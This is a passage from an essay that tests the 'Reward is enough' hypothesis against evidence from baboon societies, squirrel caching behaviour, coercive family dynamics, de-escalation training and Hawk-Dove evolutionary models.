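This counts against the idea that reward for good behaviour spread the culture, though not decisively. There were only five newcomers, and a 20-minute window would miss slower rewards. De Waal suggests that females might steer males by reacting well to certain behaviour, but Sapolsky and Share looked for this pattern and did not find it. A male who gets groomed however he behaves may also learn that aggression gains him little, even if nobody means to teach him.

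The peace began because disease killed the aggressors, not because any baboon had learned to calm them. Sapolsky and Share think a male who exploited the others' tolerance could still destroy the peace.

### Do squirrels bluff?

The squirrel in "Reward is enough" bluffs about where it has buried its nuts. Field studies provide better evidence for this behaviour than for the paper's explanation of it. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) describes eastern grey squirrels that cover sites where they have buried nothing. Two populations do this at different points in the burying sequence. Leaver, Hopewell and colleagues (2007), in *Audience effects on food caching in grey squirrels (Sciurus carolinensis)*, watched wild squirrels for signs that they protect their stores from thieves. The squirrels spaced their nuts further apart and faced away from other squirrels when burying them.

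Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, handed nuts one at a time to 23 wild fox squirrels on a California campus and filmed them. The squirrels spent an average of 7.1 seconds covering a nut when other squirrels were present and 5.1 seconds when they were alone. They also often dug a hole and moved on without using it. Delgado and colleagues found more of these unfinished holes in summer, when food was scarce, and for hazelnuts than for peanuts. They report no effect of onlookers, though if the holes were bluffs, one would expect more of them when other squirrels were present.

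Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results are inconsistent, and that some studies found no effect of other squirrels on digging. They also did not learn what happened to the nuts, so they cannot say whether the extra care prevented theft.

There is good evidence that squirrels inherit the basic movements of burying nuts. The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels with no chance to dig or handle nuts, and they still went through the motions of burying the first nuts they received, even on a bare floor. Squirrels can still vary how much effort they make, and when.

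*Catch me if you can*, a study of mice that dodge pursuers, describes the psychologist Robert Mitchell's four levels of deception. The first is always on display, like a flower that resembles a bee fly. The second is an inherited response to a trigger. At the third level, an animal has learned from reward that an act works, and at the fourth, it intends to deceive. A squirrel that turns its back whenever it sees a rival could be at the second level. To place it at the third, researchers would have to show that squirrels protect their nuts more after thefts and less after a long period without any.

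### Families that reward outbursts

The clearest evidence that reward shapes how people deal with an aggressor comes from families, where reward often teaches people to give in. The psychologist Gerald Patterson and others at the Oregon Social Learning Center studied homes with aggressive children. Crosby (1987) recounts in *Family Process Code Manual* that the group spent three years designing a system for coding what family members do to one another, especially coercive behaviour. From January 1968 the centre used it with every family referred for treatment. The observers recorded acts in order, so the researchers could study what tended to follow a child's outburst as well as how often outbursts occurred.

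Suppose a child screams for sweets and the parent hands them over. The child learns that screaming gets sweets, and the parent learns that handing them over ends the screaming. Psychologists call the parent's side of this negative reinforcement, because the reward is that something unpleasant stops. In *The aggressive child* (1976), Patterson describes such a child as "victim and architect" of a coercive system. He found that many boys with conduct problems behaved disruptively at higher rates than other boys, and concluded that they manipulated the people around them. *Coercive family processes* later found that the model fitted five-year-old boys and girls about equally well.

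A parent can learn this policy even if it makes life worse. Suppose an outburst lasts ten minutes if the parent refuses and one minute if the parent gives in. Giving in saves nine minutes each time. But if refusing leads to one outburst a week and giving in leads to two a day, the parent who gives in endures 14 minutes a week instead of ten. The reward for giving in is immediate, while the harm is spread over later outbursts that the parent may never connect with it. The two-mood model has the same conflict between what works best during an outburst and what works best as a habit.

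Mitnick, Slep and colleagues (2026), in *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?*, looked for the pattern in 209 couples aged 14 to 18. Each couple discussed real disagreements and tried to build a Lego model against a loud clock, with $5 promised to whoever did the better job. The researchers compared how often one partner backed down after the other became more hostile with how often they backed down after friendlier behaviour. Couples in which hostility was more effective by this measure reported more verbal and physical aggression.

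The comparison with friendlier behaviour matters because, according to coercion theory, people favour whichever tactic works more often. If shouting succeeds three times in five and asking nicely only once in five, shouting should become more common. But the study measured aggression and backing down at about the same time, so some partners may have learned to be aggressive because the others backed down, or the others may have backed down because aggressive partners frightened them.

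Trials of parent training test the causal claim more directly. The training teaches parents to reward good behaviour and to respond to outbursts with brief, consistent penalties, so that children no longer gain from outbursts. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Furlong and colleagues combined 13 trials of group programmes for parents of children aged 3 to 12. Conduct problems fell by about half a standard deviation according to parents, and by slightly less in independent assessments. Forgatch and DeGarmo randomly assigned 238 recently separated mothers of young sons to a training programme or a comparison group. Over the next nine years, police arrested the sons of the trained mothers less often.

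These programmes change several things at once, including how warm parents are, so the trials do not prove that removing the reward for outbursts accounts for the whole effect. Still, the results suggest that a child's aggression depends partly on what the child gains from it.

This evidence both supports and weakens the claim that reward is enough. Reward clearly teaches people to deal with an aggressor, since parents discover without instruction how to end an outburst. But it teaches many of them to appease, which leaves them worse off in the long term, and they improve after someone explains a better policy. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that these parents are failing to maximise reward over time. The hypothesis would then hold for an ideal maximiser, but actual learners could still miss the policy that yields the most reward, even after years of daily practice.

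### How professionals learn to calm people

People whose job is to calm others rely heavily on instruction. The FBI teaches crisis negotiators a sequence that begins with active listening, such as repeating a person's last words or naming their emotion. The negotiator then shows empathy, builds rapport, and only then tries to influence what the person does. Trainees hear explanations, watch experienced negotiators and practise in role-plays. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2006 that FBI agents used more active listening in role-plays after such a course, but we can't tell from role-plays how they would do in a real siege.

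Feedback on a role-play is a kind of judge reward, so the training includes some trial and error. Real encounters also provide an outcome reward, but a negotiator may see few sieges in a career, and a bad mistake can kill someone. Most of what a beginner knows therefore has to come from other people's experience.

The evidence that de-escalation training works is modest. Engel, McManus and Herold (2020) found 64 evaluations of it from a 40-year period, mostly in nursing and psychiatry. They tended to report slight to moderate improvements and few harms, but nearly all had weak designs. A 2017 Cochrane review found no eligible randomised trials of de-escalation for aggression caused by psychosis.

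One of the stronger tests took place in Louisville, Kentucky, where the police department trained groups of officers to calm people, in a random order. Engel and colleagues reported in 2022 that incidents involving force fell by 28% after training, injuries to civilians by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The course also taught officers to keep their distance and take more time, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding confrontations rather than calming anyone.

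A skill that people usually learn from teachers could still have begun with trial and error. Negotiators developed many of their methods after sieges that ended badly, then taught them to later recruits. They learned these methods partly from reward, but as a whole profession over several decades rather than within one learner's experience.

### Whether evolution counts as reward maximisation

In reply to evidence of inherited ability, Silver and colleagues write that "reproductive success can be seen as one possible reward signal". On this view, evolution maximises that reward over many generations and provides the brain a baby starts with. The baby then learns by trial and error from its own rewards, in ways that serve reproduction. Silver and colleagues also suggest that reward could drive imitation, as when a baby copies its mother.

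The reply is a reasonable account of where abilities come from. But it means that a display would support the hypothesis whether the animal inherited it, copied it or learned it from reward, so finding out which of these happened can no longer test the hypothesis.

Choosing the reward after seeing the behaviour makes this worse. Delgado and colleagues predicted that squirrels would inspect nuts more carefully when rivals were near. But one sign of inspection, a quick flick of the head, declined faster over the session when other squirrels were present. Delgado and colleagues suggest that inspecting takes time, or that head flicks might alert rivals to food. Either may be true, but an explanation based on benefits and drawbacks could also have fitted the opposite result.

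Evolution also fits the idea of a single maximiser poorly when animals have to deal with each other. In the Hawk-Dove game, selection settles where Hawks and Doves both get an average payoff of 2/3, although everyone would get 1 if all played Dove. Each animal's inherited policy is a best response to the rest of the population, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Silver and colleagues proposed reward maximisation as an alternative to equilibrium, but in this model of aggression, maximising reproductive success produces an equilibrium.

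Narrower versions of the claim remain testable because they specify the reward in advance. The Hawk-Dove model predicts more fighting where prizes are larger or injuries milder, and researchers can estimate both before they count fights. Coercion theory predicts that a child will have fewer outbursts once outbursts stop getting the child what they want, and trials of parent training broadly support this.
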